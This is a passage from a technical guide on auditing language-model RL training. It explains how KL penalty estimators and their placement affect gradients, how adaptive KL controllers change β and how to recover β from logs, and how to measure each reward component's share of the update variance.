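| "maybe" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | 0.173 | 0.173 |

Both averages equal the exact KL. They must agree because $r$ averages 1 when the tokens come from the policy, so the extra $r - 1$ in K3 averages zero. That term also cancels much of the noise, so the standard deviation is 0.11 for K3 and 0.57 for K1.

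The estimators can disagree badly on a single rollout, where K1 can be negative but K3 can't. K3 also doesn't show the direction of the drift. A token gets 0.307 if the policy makes it half as likely as the reference policy does, but also if the policy makes it about 2.5 times as likely. Logging each token's log probability under both models avoids the problem, because a reader can then compute either estimator. The KLs of 4 to 18 in the four-rollout example are sums of K1.

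### Two halves of the gradient

An estimator can have the right average and still train the policy wrongly. The optimizer needs the gradient of an average over the policy's own responses, and the policy's weights affect that average in two ways. They change the cost of a given response, and they change how often the policy writes it. Write $k(y)$ for the estimate on response $y$. Applying the product rule to $\sum_y \pi(y)\,k(y)$, with $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, gives

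$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[k] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\log\pi]$$

If the KL is in the loss, automatic differentiation produces only the first half, because it can't differentiate through the sampling. If the KL is in the reward, the code treats $k$ as a fixed number and produces only the second half.

The KL gradient has two parts, and each placement of the penalty keeps only one. The loss keeps the derivative of the estimator itself, and the reward keeps the part that comes from changes in the sampling probabilities. For K1 the derivative is $\nabla K1 = \nabla\log\pi$, since the reference policy is fixed, and it averages to zero over the policy's own samples because the probabilities always sum to 1. Putting K1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient on average, while putting it in the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero. For K3 neither part averages to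 zero, so both placements are biased.

The table shows how much this matters in the three-token model. It gives the expected push from each placement on each token's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) when β is 1.

| Placement | "yes" (overused) | "no" (underused) | "maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward (the exact gradient) | −0.260 | +0.217 | +0.043 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
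| K3 in the reward | −0.010 | −0.033 | +0.043 |
| K3 in the loss | −0.250 | +0.250 | 0 |

With K1 in the loss, the dashboard would show a penalty of 0.173, but that penalty would not systematically move the policy toward the reference. K3 in the loss moves the policy in roughly the right direction because it follows the gradient of the opposite divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is also minimized when the two policies match.

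K3 in the reward is the unusual case because it makes "no" even rarer, although the policy already gives "no" half the probability that the reference policy does. Each sampled "no" receives a positive penalty, so training lowers its probability. This increases $r$ for that token, which increases K3 in turn, so the process looks like a runaway loop.

Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the pull of K3 in the loss is a side effect of its noise-reducing term, $r - 1$. They multiply this term by a factor λ. The estimate stays correct on average for any λ, but the pull is proportional to λ and disappears at zero. So two runs could log the same average KL with the same β and regularize by very different amounts.

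A third estimator, K2, is half the square of K1. Its average is slightly wrong (0.180 instead of 0.173 in the three-token model), but its derivative is the log ratio times $\nabla\log\pi$, so using K2 in the loss gives the exact gradient for a single choice like this one.

### The four placements in real runs

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested the four placements by training two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the MATH competition problems. β was 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1, and the reference policy was the starting model. All rollouts came from the current policy, so stale samples could not confound the result. Each prompt had five responses, and the baseline for each was the average reward of the other four.

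| Placement | Result |
|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Unstable for Llama at every β except 0.1, and for Qwen at 1 |
| K3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β, for both models |
| K3 in the loss | Stable |

The stable runs with K1 in the loss performed about as well as runs without a KL penalty, as a zero expected gradient predicts. Shah and colleagues suggest that the term still adds noise, and that this noise made the other runs unstable. The paper's text and figure caption contradict each other for Qwen with K1 in the loss at β = 0.1.

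Of the two stable placements, K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6.21% higher, in relative terms, on mathematics and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's were 15.94% higher on mathematics and 3.65% higher on the sciences. Separate runs used each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both halves of the gradient. These runs also beat K3 in the loss.

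Shah and colleagues conclude that unbiased gradients should be the default. Their ranking of the placements is consistent, but its cause is hard to identify because they compared the placements at equal β, and the same β doesn't mean the same strength. For example, suppose the reference policy gives a right and a wrong answer 50% each, the right answer earns 1, and β is 0.1. With the intended KL penalty, the best policy gives the wrong answer about 0.005% of the time. With the opposite divergence, which K3 in the loss follows, the figure is 4.8% by Tang and Munos's formula. Some of the gap in scores could therefore come from strength rather than bias. Shah and colleagues also compared the entropy and drift of the two sets of models, but neither directly explained the gap.

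Tang and Munos get around this by plotting reward against KL. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, K1 in the loss drifted the most for the same reward, while K3 in the loss followed much the same curve as the exact per-token gradient. Their explanation for K3's result is that the two directions of the divergence are nearly equal when the policy is close to the reference policy, but differ when it is far away. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL alone, the exact per-token gradient reduced the divergence but K3 in the loss made little progress. It is probably fine to read K3 in the loss as an ordinary KL penalty for a short run that stayed near its reference policy, but not for a long run that drifted far from it.

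The stable result for K1 in the reward may not carry over to GRPO. Yao and colleagues tried a KL penalty in the reward under GRPO on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, and all three runs collapsed. One relevant difference is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, while the baseline in Shah and colleagues' experiment doesn't. If correctness and the KL penalty are the only reward terms and every rollout in a group is correct, this division cancels the penalty's coefficient β, just as it cancels the format weight among equally correct rollouts. Lowering β therefore doesn't weaken the penalty on problems the model always solves.

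Yao and colleagues state the problem more generally. They show that for a yes-or-no reward with success rate $p$, GRPO's normalization makes GRPO maximize $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, which multiplies the reward's gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. That factor is 2 when $p$ is 50% and about 10 when $p$ is 99%. A KL penalty inside the reward is rescaled the same way, so its effective strength depends on how hard the prompt is. This is a good reason to expect problems, but the two experiments also used different models and data, and neither isolates the division as the cause.

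Using K3 in the loss can also cause training problems. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, trained a model that fills in masked tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. Such models have no exact token probabilities, so they approximated the likelihood of the whole response. On Sudoku, training collapsed with K1, stagnated with K3 and was stable with K2. They attribute K3's problem to its ratio, which turns a large difference in log likelihood into an enormous number.

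### Charging a token for what follows it

Each token in a response affects which tokens come next and how far they drift from the reference model. The full gradient of the KL penalty therefore penalizes each token for its own log ratio and for all the later ones. A per-token loss leaves out the later ones. Tang and Munos call the result a partial gradient at best, and it remains partial even if the estimator is exact for each token.

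Take a four-token response with K1 values of 0.7, 0, −0.2 and 0.5. Before β, each method charges the tokens as follows:

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of K1 in GRPO's reward | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum from this token onward | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| K2 in the loss | 0.7 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

Before any normalization, the first two methods have the same average effect, because a token can't change what came before it and the penalties on earlier tokens cancel out. Summing from each token onward is less noisy, and PPO does this more or less automatically. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that PPO-style training usually adds the reward model's score at the end of the response but spreads the KL penalty over the tokens, so the reward still to come after a given token leaves out the penalties on earlier tokens.

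In Tang and Munos's imitation experiment, gradients for the whole sequence reduced the KL much faster than the best per-token version, and reducing noise helped further.

Yao and colleagues built a variant of GRPO on this idea. They compute the advantage from the correctness reward alone, then at each token subtract β times the sum of K1 from that token onward. On the 2024 AIME competition, their 30-billion-parameter model solved 63.9% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts, against 51.3% with the KL penalty in the loss and 53.1% with no penalty. The larger model may not be typical, because with the 4-billion-parameter model, putting the penalty in the loss did better than the variant, at 46.5% against 41.1%. An auditor should still know about the variant because it puts the penalty in the advantage, rather than in the reward or a separate loss term, and gives each token in a rollout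 its own advantage.

### Corrected penalties and zero coefficients

DeepSeek's engineers kept K3 in the loss for DeepSeek-V3.2 but multiplied it by the ratio of the current policy to the old policy that sampled the token:

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,(r - 1 - \log r)$$

They introduced the ratio to correct for stale samples. It also restores the missing half of the gradient, because the ratio itself depends on the weights. Differentiating the product leaves

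$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla\log\pi$$

which is the correct gradient for a single token. On the first update after sampling the ratio equals 1, apart from any engine mismatch, so the logged penalty is the same with or without the correction while the gradient is different. Nobody can tell from a KL chart which version a run used. That takes the code.

The correction matters most for tokens that have become very unlikely under the policy. If the policy gives a token probability 0.001 and the reference policy gives it 0.5, then $r$ is 500. The uncorrected loss multiplies $\nabla\log\pi$ by −499, while the exact factor is −6.2, before the importance ratio shrinks it further. DeepSeek's engineers report that the large factors make updates noisy, degrade the samples and destabilize training. Yao and colleagues point out that a correction of this kind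 still doesn't account for a token's effect on the KL penalty at later tokens.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* also reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that mathematics can do best with a weak penalty or none. A run that acts on this has several values of β at the same step, so the log needs the β that applied to each rollout. (β can also change during the run, which is a separate problem.)

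Many recipes now set β to zero. Shah and colleagues cite DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, as arguing against a KL penalty because it restricts exploration and uses memory. In their own test on predicting what code will do, the run without a penalty performed best. The published formula may still include the term. *DeepTool* (2026), on models that reason with tools, gives a loss that includes K3 but lists a KL coefficient of 0.0 in its settings, so someone who read only the formula would count a component that contributed nothing. A dashboard can lead to the same mistake, since code may keep measuring the divergence from the reference policy when β is zero. The curve is then a useful measurement of drift, but the policy wasn't optimized for it.

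### What the placement does to the logs

Moving the KL penalty from the reward to the loss changes every number in the four-rollout example, including those that seem unrelated to it.

| | A | B | C | D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 4 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 10 |
| Total, KL in the reward | 1.02 | 0.46 | −0.12 | −0.86 | 0.125 |
| Advantage | 1.28 | 0.48 | −0.35 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Total, KL in the loss | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.325 |
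| Advantage | 1.25 | 0.61 | −0.53 | −1.34 | 0 |

When the KL penalty is part of the reward, it also enters the group's baseline, so only differences in KL within the group affect the advantages. Rollout C is wrong, but its KL is below the group's mean of 10, so the penalty raises its advantage from −0.53 to −0.35. If all four rollouts had a KL of 10, the penalty would lower the reward curve by 0.20 and leave the advantages unchanged.

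A KL penalty in the loss has no baseline subtracted from it, so it acts on each token regardless of what the other rollouts did. It also appears in neither the rewards nor the advantages, so the reward curve can keep rising while the policy drifts far from the reference model. When the penalty is in the reward, each extra unit of KL lowers the curve by β. Reward curves from the two kinds of run are therefore hard to compare, even when the models are equally good.

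If a log has the components for individual rollouts, where the KL penalty acts is easy to test. Rollout A's correctness, format and length contributions add up to 1.10. A logged total of 1.02 means the code subtracted the KL penalty before it recorded the reward. A total of 1.10 is less conclusive, because some code records the score first and subtracts the penalty afterwards.

Published descriptions are a weak substitute for this test. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes GRPO as normally putting the KL penalty in the loss, but warns that other versions exist. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as putting the penalty in the reward, which contradicts GRPO's original formula.

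### A hidden charge for length

A KL penalty that sums over tokens also charges for length when it is in the reward. In the four-rollout example, the KLs range from 4 to 18, which suggests that D drifted much further than A. Dividing by length removes most of the difference:

| | A | C | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| KL | 4 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| KL per token | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
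| KL contribution | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.36 |

D is slightly closer to the reference policy per token than A is, but its KL penalty is four and a half times as large. A straight-line fit through the four points gives about 18 units of KL per 1,000 tokens. At β = 0.02, that lowers the reward by 0.37, on top of the explicit length penalty of 0.50. The combined penalty is therefore about 0.87 per 1,000 tokens, and deleting the length term would remove only a little over half of it.

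The hidden part also changes during training. At the first step the policy usually matches the reference policy, so KL is zero and extra tokens add no penalty. As the policy drifts, each token adds a larger penalty, even with β fixed. Responses could therefore start to shorten halfway through a run without any change in settings.

*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), on answering questions across languages, makes the same point about a penalty for drifting from a teacher model. When the penalty is summed over tokens, its effective strength is β times the length. The paper proposes averaging over tokens instead. In a reward, though, averaging could encourage the policy to pad its responses to reduce the penalty. A response with a KL of 12 over 600 tokens averages 0.020, and adding 200 tokens that match the reference policy exactly would lower that to 0.015.

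KL may also grow faster than linearly with response length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work on training directly from preference pairs, without sampled rollouts, in which longer responses accumulated disproportionately more KL.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that responses from plain PPO grew almost to the maximum length, while PPO with a KL penalty produced shorter ones, which it attributes to the KL constraint. But learned reward models often score long answers higher, and any limit on the policy's drift would make that preference harder to exploit. The shorter responses are therefore consistent with the KL penalty acting as a hidden length penalty, but they don't prove it. A better test would compare a summed penalty with an averaged one at the same KL per token.

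A KL penalty in the reward also penalizes a token for the KL of later tokens, because the token's gradient includes their penalties. A per-token penalty in the loss doesn't do this in the same way. Suppose a model has finished one attempt at a problem and can either stop or try again. Zhao and colleagues observe that this decision takes very few tokens while an attempt takes hundreds, and they argue that the summed penalty therefore restrains the attempts far more than the decision. This is true of the decision's own tokens, but if the penalty is in the reward, the decision to try again is also penalized for the next attempt. If that attempt has 300 tokens with a KL of 0.02 each, it adds 6 to the total KL, which lowers the reward by 0.12 at a coefficient of 0.02. With the penalty in the loss, the decision isn't penalized for those tokens. A model that stopped checking its work when the penalty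 was in the reward may therefore have been responding to the KL penalty, even if the recipe had no length term.

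## Recovering the KL coefficient when a controller changes it

The β in a configuration file may be only a starting value. An adaptive KL controller compares the measured KL with a target after each batch, raising β if the KL is above the target and lowering it if the KL is below. Under one common setting, β can grow fifty-fold in 100 updates, so KL contributions computed from the starting value can be badly wrong.

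The usual controller comes from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an OpenAI paper on training GPT-2 to continue and summarize text. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made the models hard to compare. For some experiments, the researchers therefore chose a target KL and let β vary.

### The update rule and its variants

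The controller computes a relative error, clips it, and multiplies β by a number close to 1:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + K e_t)$$

Because of the clip, a KL of twice the target has the same effect as a KL 20% above it. The gain $K$ sets how fast β changes, and Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) restate the rule for their training library, RL4LMs, but generally set $K$ to 0.2. With that gain, β grows by at most 4% an update, which is enough to double it in about 18 updates and multiply it by 50 in 100. With a gain of 0.1, 100 updates multiply β by at most about 7. Replaying an RL4LMs run with the original paper's gain could therefore put β off by a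 factor of seven after 100 updates.

These speed limits are useful even without a KL log. In one experiment, Ramamurthy and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews for 64,000 steps, with a policy update every 1,280 steps and a starting β of 0.1. If the controller ran once per policy update, it ran 50 times, and β must have ended between 0.013 and 0.71 whatever the KL did. (One of their settings was an infinite target, for which the formula is undefined, so the code must have handled that case separately.)

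Much open-source code replaces $K$ with $n/H$, where $n$ is the number of rollouts in the batch and $H$ is a "horizon", often 10,000. With that horizon, a batch of 1,024 gives a gain of 0.102, close to Ziegler and colleagues' value, while a batch of 64 gives 0.0064. Doubling β takes at least about 35,000 rollouts in either case, so the speed per rollout hardly depends on the batch size. A replay must still use the same $n$ as the code. If the code counts rollouts on all eight GPUs and the reader counts those on one, the replayed β changes at an eighth of the true speed.

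An exponential version sets $\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\, e^{K e_t}$. The difference in a single update is tiny (4.08% against 4%), but equal and opposite errors cancel exactly under the exponential rule. Under the linear rule, a 4% rise followed by a 4% fall leaves β at 99.84% of its starting value, and 100 such pairs lower it by 15%.

Some rules change β in large steps. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), on scientific argumentation with small Llama models, multiplies β by 1.5 if the KL is more than 20% above its target of 0.03, divides it by 1.5 if the KL is more than 20% below, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. β stays between 0.02 and 0.15, a range it can cross in five updates. The listed training settings don't include a starting value, but this matters less because β is bounded. Once the true β and a replayed one are at the same bound at the same time, they agree from then on.

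Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, uses PID control, a standard engineering method, to train an agent that works with images and video. The rule responds to the current error, the accumulated past error and the latest change in the error:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,\big(1 + 0.30\,e_t + 0.05\,I_t + 0.10\,\Delta e_t\big)$$

Here $I_t$ is the running sum of errors, limited to ±5, and $\Delta e_t$ is the change in the error since the previous update. A floor and a ceiling then limit the new β. Because the formula multiplies β, a nonzero running sum keeps changing β even after the error returns to zero. Suppose the error stays at 0.2 for 25 updates, raising the sum from 0 to its limit of 5. If the KL then returns to the target and stays there, β still grows by 25% per update, since 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. A rising β therefore doesn't prove that the KL is currently above its target under this rule.

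Replaying Zhou's controller requires the running sum, the previous error, the smoothed KL that the rule uses instead of the raw KL, and the length of the warm-up period, which omits the change term. It also requires the code, because the description leaves the error ambiguous. The formula defines the error as KL minus the target, but Zhou adds that in practice this difference is divided by the target. With a KL of 0.18 and a target of 0.15, the error is 0.03 without the division and 0.2 with it.

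| Rule | Largest rise in one update | Fastest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, $K$ = 0.1 | 2% | 35 updates |
| RL4LMs, $K$ = 0.2 | 4% | 18 updates |
| Batch of 64 over a horizon of 10,000 | 0.13% | 542 updates |
| Exponential, $K$ = 0.2 | 4.1% | 17 updates |
| *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* | 50% | 2 updates |
| Zhou | No fixed limit below the ceiling on β | Depends on past errors |

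Other rules change β without a KL target, so a KL log doesn't help replay them. *expo* (2026) multiplies a base β by a bounded function of the batch's accuracy, so a replay needs the accuracy log. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adjusts its KL coefficient according to the sign of a student model's average reward from a teacher's signal. A hand-set schedule is easier to replay. *KDRL* (2025) lowers its coefficient by a fixed amount per step until it reaches a floor, so the step number and the settings are enough to recover it.

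### A penalty that works like a constraint

With a fixed β, the designers set the price of drift, and training determines how far the policy goes. With a controller, they set the distance, and the controller searches for the price that holds the policy there. This is close to the method of Lagrange multipliers, which turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one. To maximize the expected reward $\mathbb{E}[r]$ from the other terms while keeping the KL at or below a target, one maximizes

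$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,(\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}})$$

and adjusts β until the constraint holds. At the solution, β is the extra reward that one more unit of KL would make available. If β settles at 0.05 with a target of 12, raising the target to 13 would let the policy earn roughly 0.05 more from the other terms.

If a reference policy opens half its responses with a summary, and the reward adds $r$ to the score of each response that does, the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the reference odds of opening with a summary by $e^{r/\beta}$.

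| Setting | β | Responses with a summary | KL | KL contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment of 1 | 0.72 | 80% | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| Payment of 2, β fixed | 0.72 | 94% | 0.47 | −0.34 |
| Payment of 2, controller holds the KL | 1.44 | 80% | 0.19 | −0.28 |

When the reward terms other than the KL penalty double under a controller, β doubles too and the policy ends up where it was. A component chart would show a KL penalty twice as large because the other terms were pushing harder against an unchanged KL target, even if the designers were no more worried about drift. The extra pressure could come from a higher weight on some component or from a reward model flaw that the policy has begun to exploit. Longer responses can also raise β if the KL is a sum over tokens.

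As long as the controller keeps the KL at its target, only the relative weights of the other terms matter. Doubling all of those weights eventually doubles β and changes little else. Values of β from two runs are therefore comparable only if the runs' rewards have the same scale.

Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a continuation and relied partly on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. When a controller adjusts the KL coefficient, the KL target determines how much of that protection the model gets, so the target reflects the designers' priority.

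A similar rule can control the randomness, or entropy, of a policy's output. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) shows a run with a constant entropy bonus in which entropy was stable early on but fluctuated drastically after step 200. The paper proposes raising the bonus coefficient when entropy falls below a chosen range and lowering it when entropy rises above that range. Here too, the coefficient changes in response to the run, without a new decision by its designers.

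The KL constraint is only approximate, mainly because β takes time to adjust. Early in training the KL is near zero, so the controller cuts β by the maximum amount at each update. With $K$ = 0.2, fifty of these updates take β from 0.1 to 0.013. If the KL then rises above the target, β needs at least 52 updates to return to 0.1, and the KL may overshoot in the meantime. β also keeps rising while the KL is above the target, even if the KL is already falling, so β peaks just as the KL returns to the target. The controller uses only the batch average, which can be on target while some prompts have drifted much further than others.

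### Reading, dividing and replaying

The simplest way to recover β is to read it from the log, if the code recorded the value that multiplied each batch's KL. If it didn't, β is the magnitude of the logged KL contribution divided by the logged KL. For example, a contribution of −0.6 at a KL of 12 means β was 0.05.

Division also works on single rollouts, and in the four-rollout example it gives 0.02 every time: 0.08/4, 0.24/12, 0.12/6 and 0.36/18. The estimate is most precise for rollouts with a high KL, since rounding the contribution to two decimals leaves β uncertain by about 6% for rollout A but only 1.4% for D. If the quotients within a batch differ by more than rounding allows, the code may have clipped some contributions or used several values of β. A quotient of exactly 1 probably means the logged "KL loss" is the raw KL before weighting.

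If the log has neither β nor the contribution, the remaining option is to replay the controller from its starting value and the KL series. This example uses a starting β of 0.02, a target of 8 and $K$ = 0.2:

| Batch | Mean KL | β used | Clipped error | Multiplier for the next β | KL contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0200 | 0.200 | 1.040 | −0.200 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.0208 | 0.200 | 1.040 | −0.250 |
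| 3 | 9 | 0.0216 | 0.125 | 1.025 | −0.195 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.0222 | −0.125 | 0.975 | −0.155 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.0216 | 0 | 1.000 | −0.173 |

The raw errors for the first two batches are 0.25 and 0.50, and the clip reduces both to 0.20. The contribution shrinks by more than a third from batch 2 to batch 4 even though β rises, so a chart of the contribution alone would make it look as if the controller were relaxing the penalty.

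Even one logged contribution helps check the replay. If the contribution for batch 4 is −0.155, dividing its magnitude by 7 gives 0.0221, which matches the replay within rounding. A mismatch would mean that the gain, the target, the starting value or the KL series is wrong.

β can't be recovered from the trained model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* uses the fact that, at the optimum, the log ratio between a trained model and its reference equals the reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt. Comparing the two models therefore gives the ratio of reward to β but neither number separately. In the summary example, rewards of 1 and 2 lead to identical policies when β is 0.72 and 1.44, respectively.

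### Errors in the recovered value

Training code may update the controller before it writes the log. The row for batch 2 would then show a β of 0.0216, although the penalty used 0.0208. The error is at most about 4% with the RL4LMs rule but can reach 50% with the stepwise rule. Dividing each row's contribution by its KL reveals the shift, because the result will match the β in the row above.

Within a batch that has a single β, the average contribution of the KL penalty is exactly −β times the average KL. This may not hold when one log entry averages over batches with different coefficients. Suppose β is 0.02 in a batch with a KL of 20, and 0.06 in a later batch with a KL of 10. The contributions are −0.40 and −0.60, which average −0.50. But the average β is 0.04 and the average KL is 15, which would give a contribution of −0.60. Dividing the average contribution by the average KL and dropping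 the minus sign gives 0.033 instead of 0.04, because this weights each batch's β by its KL.

**Units.** Ziegler and colleagues report a KL target of 8 for a whole 24-token continuation, while Ramamurthy and colleagues use targets from 0.02 to 0.1, which look like per-token averages. If someone replays the update rule with a per-token KL and a per-response target, the error stays at −0.2 throughout and β appears to fall by 4% at every update. The mistake is more obvious when β is calculated by division. The four rollouts have a per-token KL of 0.018 and an average contribution of −0.20, and dividing the size of the contribution by that KL gives a β of 11.

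**Estimators and signs.** The penalty may use K1 while the log records K3, two estimators that Shah and colleagues compared. This mismatch matters most when dividing values from single rollouts. In the three-token model, a response of three "yes" tokens and one "maybe" has a K1 of 2.08 and a K3 of 0.58. If β is 0.05, dividing the K1 penalty by the K3 value would give an estimate of 0.18. A negative quotient points to a sign convention rather than an estimator mismatch. The published reward equation for RL4LMs inverts the log ratio, so taken literally it rewards drifting from the reference policy.

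**Resumed runs.** A checkpoint may contain the model and optimizer but not the controller's state. If β had climbed from 0.02 to 1.0 before an interruption, it would restart at 0.02, a fiftieth of its previous value, and would need about 100 updates at the controller's maximum rate to recover. The log might show only a jump in the total reward followed by a rising KL. A replay that ignores the restart will give the wrong β from that point on, so an auditor should check β just before and after every restart. Zhou's controller can also lose its running sum and smoothed KL, in which case restoring β alone isn't enough.

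The controller multiplies the previous β by a factor at each update, so a mistake at one update carries through to every later value. With $K$ = 0.2, β could be anywhere between 0.66 and 1.48 times its last known value after ten missing updates, and between 0.13 and 7.1 times after fifty. A log that keeps only every tenth batch is especially easy to misread, because someone who applies one update per row will replay only a tenth of the updates.

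Small errors in the logged KL compound if they are consistent. Suppose the controller held the KL on target, but the logged KL is 5% too high because it comes from one GPU rather than all of them. The replay then wrongly raises β by 1% at every update, and after 100 updates its β is 2.7 times too large, though no single row looks wrong. Restarting the replay from every batch where the log gives β directly or lets it be calculated by division means that errors can build up only between those batches.

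### What published runs show

The clearest published example of a controller possibly going wrong comes from *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which compared PPO with and without adaptive KL control on a 125-million-parameter model trained to be helpful and harmless. With the controller and a starting β of 0.05, the reward began to fall partway through the run. Without KL control, the reward ended higher but the KL was much larger. Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall to the policy drifting so far that the KL term dominated the reward.

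That explanation is plausible, and the controller's slow response would help produce such a fall. But the charts plot reward and KL, not β, and a KL contribution can grow because either β or the KL rises. If it went from −0.3 to −1.2 because β rose from 0.05 to 0.10 while the KL rose from 6 to 12, drift and the controller would each have doubled it. If β stayed at 0.05 and the KL rose from 6 to 24, the whole change would come from drift. The comparison used one seed and had no run with a fixed β, so it can't separate the controller's effect from the penalty's. Zhu and colleagues also report some instability without the controller. Their result is stronger evidence that this setup was fragile than that adaptive control generally causes rewards to fall.

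Published starting values don't settle such questions either. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) reports an adaptive controller with starting coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4. The researchers also discarded any run whose final KL was above 20, because they had found that high KLs went with repetitive reward hacking. This filter selected against drift in addition to the KL penalty, but it wouldn't appear in a surviving run's reward log.

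*Pixelis* describes its controller more fully but still plots only the resulting KL. In its final phase, the agent keeps training on unlabelled questions, and the penalty measures drift from a moving average of the agent's own recent weights. Over 8,000 updates, the median KL was about 0.16, against a target of 0.15, and the 95th percentile was about 0.19. Without KL control, the KL rose above 0.40 and accuracy collapsed. The controller evidently kept the KL near its target, but the plot doesn't show how β changed. β can range from 0.001 to 100, and the KL curve would look equally flat if β had stayed near the bottom of that range or risen a thousandfold to offset growing pressure from the other rewards.

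## Measuring how much each term moves the update

An auditor who knows every weight, including β at each step, can compute each component's contribution to the reward from the log. But GRPO's baseline cancels whatever the rollouts in a group have in common, so a component affects the update only through its differences within the group. A component's average is therefore a poor guide to its influence. A format check that every rollout passes adds the same amount to each reward and has no effect on the update, while Nemotron 3 Nano's length bonus averages zero and can still change it.

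### Splitting the variance

A better measure uses the spread of the totals within a group. Write $c_k$ for the weighted contribution of component $k$, counting the KL penalty as a component if it is in the reward. Since the total $R$ is the sum of the $c_k$, its variance splits exactly:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \sum_k \mathrm{Cov}(c_k, R), \qquad \text{share}_k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c_k, R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

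A component's variance share is its covariance with the total reward, divided by the variance of the total. This applies a standard identity for sums to reward logs. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same identity to study how one component can dominate GRPO's normalization.

In the four-rollout example, the length contributions are −0.10, −0.30, −0.20 and −0.50, which differ from their mean by 0.175, −0.025, 0.075 and −0.225. The totals differ from their own mean by 0.895, 0.335, −0.245 and −0.985. Multiplying the two lists of differences item by item and averaging gives 0.088. Dividing that by the variance of the totals, 0.486, gives a length share of 18.1%.

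The table below also covers a second group, which differs from the first only in that C and D have correct answers too and D finishes exactly at the 1,000-token limit.

| Component | Mean, two correct | Share, two correct | Mean, all correct | Share, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.50 | 63.3% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Length | −0.275 | 18.1% | −0.275 | 41.7% |
| KL | −0.20 | 11.9% | −0.20 | 31.4% |
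| Format | 0.10 | 6.7% | 0.10 | 26.9% |

In the second group, correctness has its highest possible mean and no influence. The other three components contribute exactly what they did before, but together they now determine the whole update. (Some recipes remove all-correct groups, and then these shares never reach the model.)

A term can account for a large share of the total variance without varying much itself. The length term's own variance is only 4.5% of the total, and the rest of its 18.1% share comes from its covariance with the other terms. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the variance came from covariance between rewards when they trained a tool-calling model. It was 34% with two separately normalized rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four. In the first four-rollout group, covariance accounts for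 40%.

The share doesn't predict the effect of removing a term, because it splits each overlap evenly between two components. Deleting the length term from the first group would cut the variance by 32%, not by its 18% share.

A reward's scale also affects how much it moves the update. *CorrGRPO* includes an example with three rewards, two of them almost perfectly correlated and the third on a much larger scale. The third reward's own variance is 91.1% of the total, and its variance share, which includes its covariance with the other two, is 93.3%. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that GRPO's advantages tend to correlate more strongly with higher-variance components.

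Shares can also be negative. Suppose a correct response has a length penalty of 0.5 and a wrong one has a penalty of 0.1. The total rewards are 0.5 and −0.1, a gap of 0.6. Correctness adds 1.0 to the gap and length subtracts 0.4, so their shares are 167% and −67%. The logging code shouldn't clip shares at zero, because an auditor would want to see that a component opposed the update in that group.

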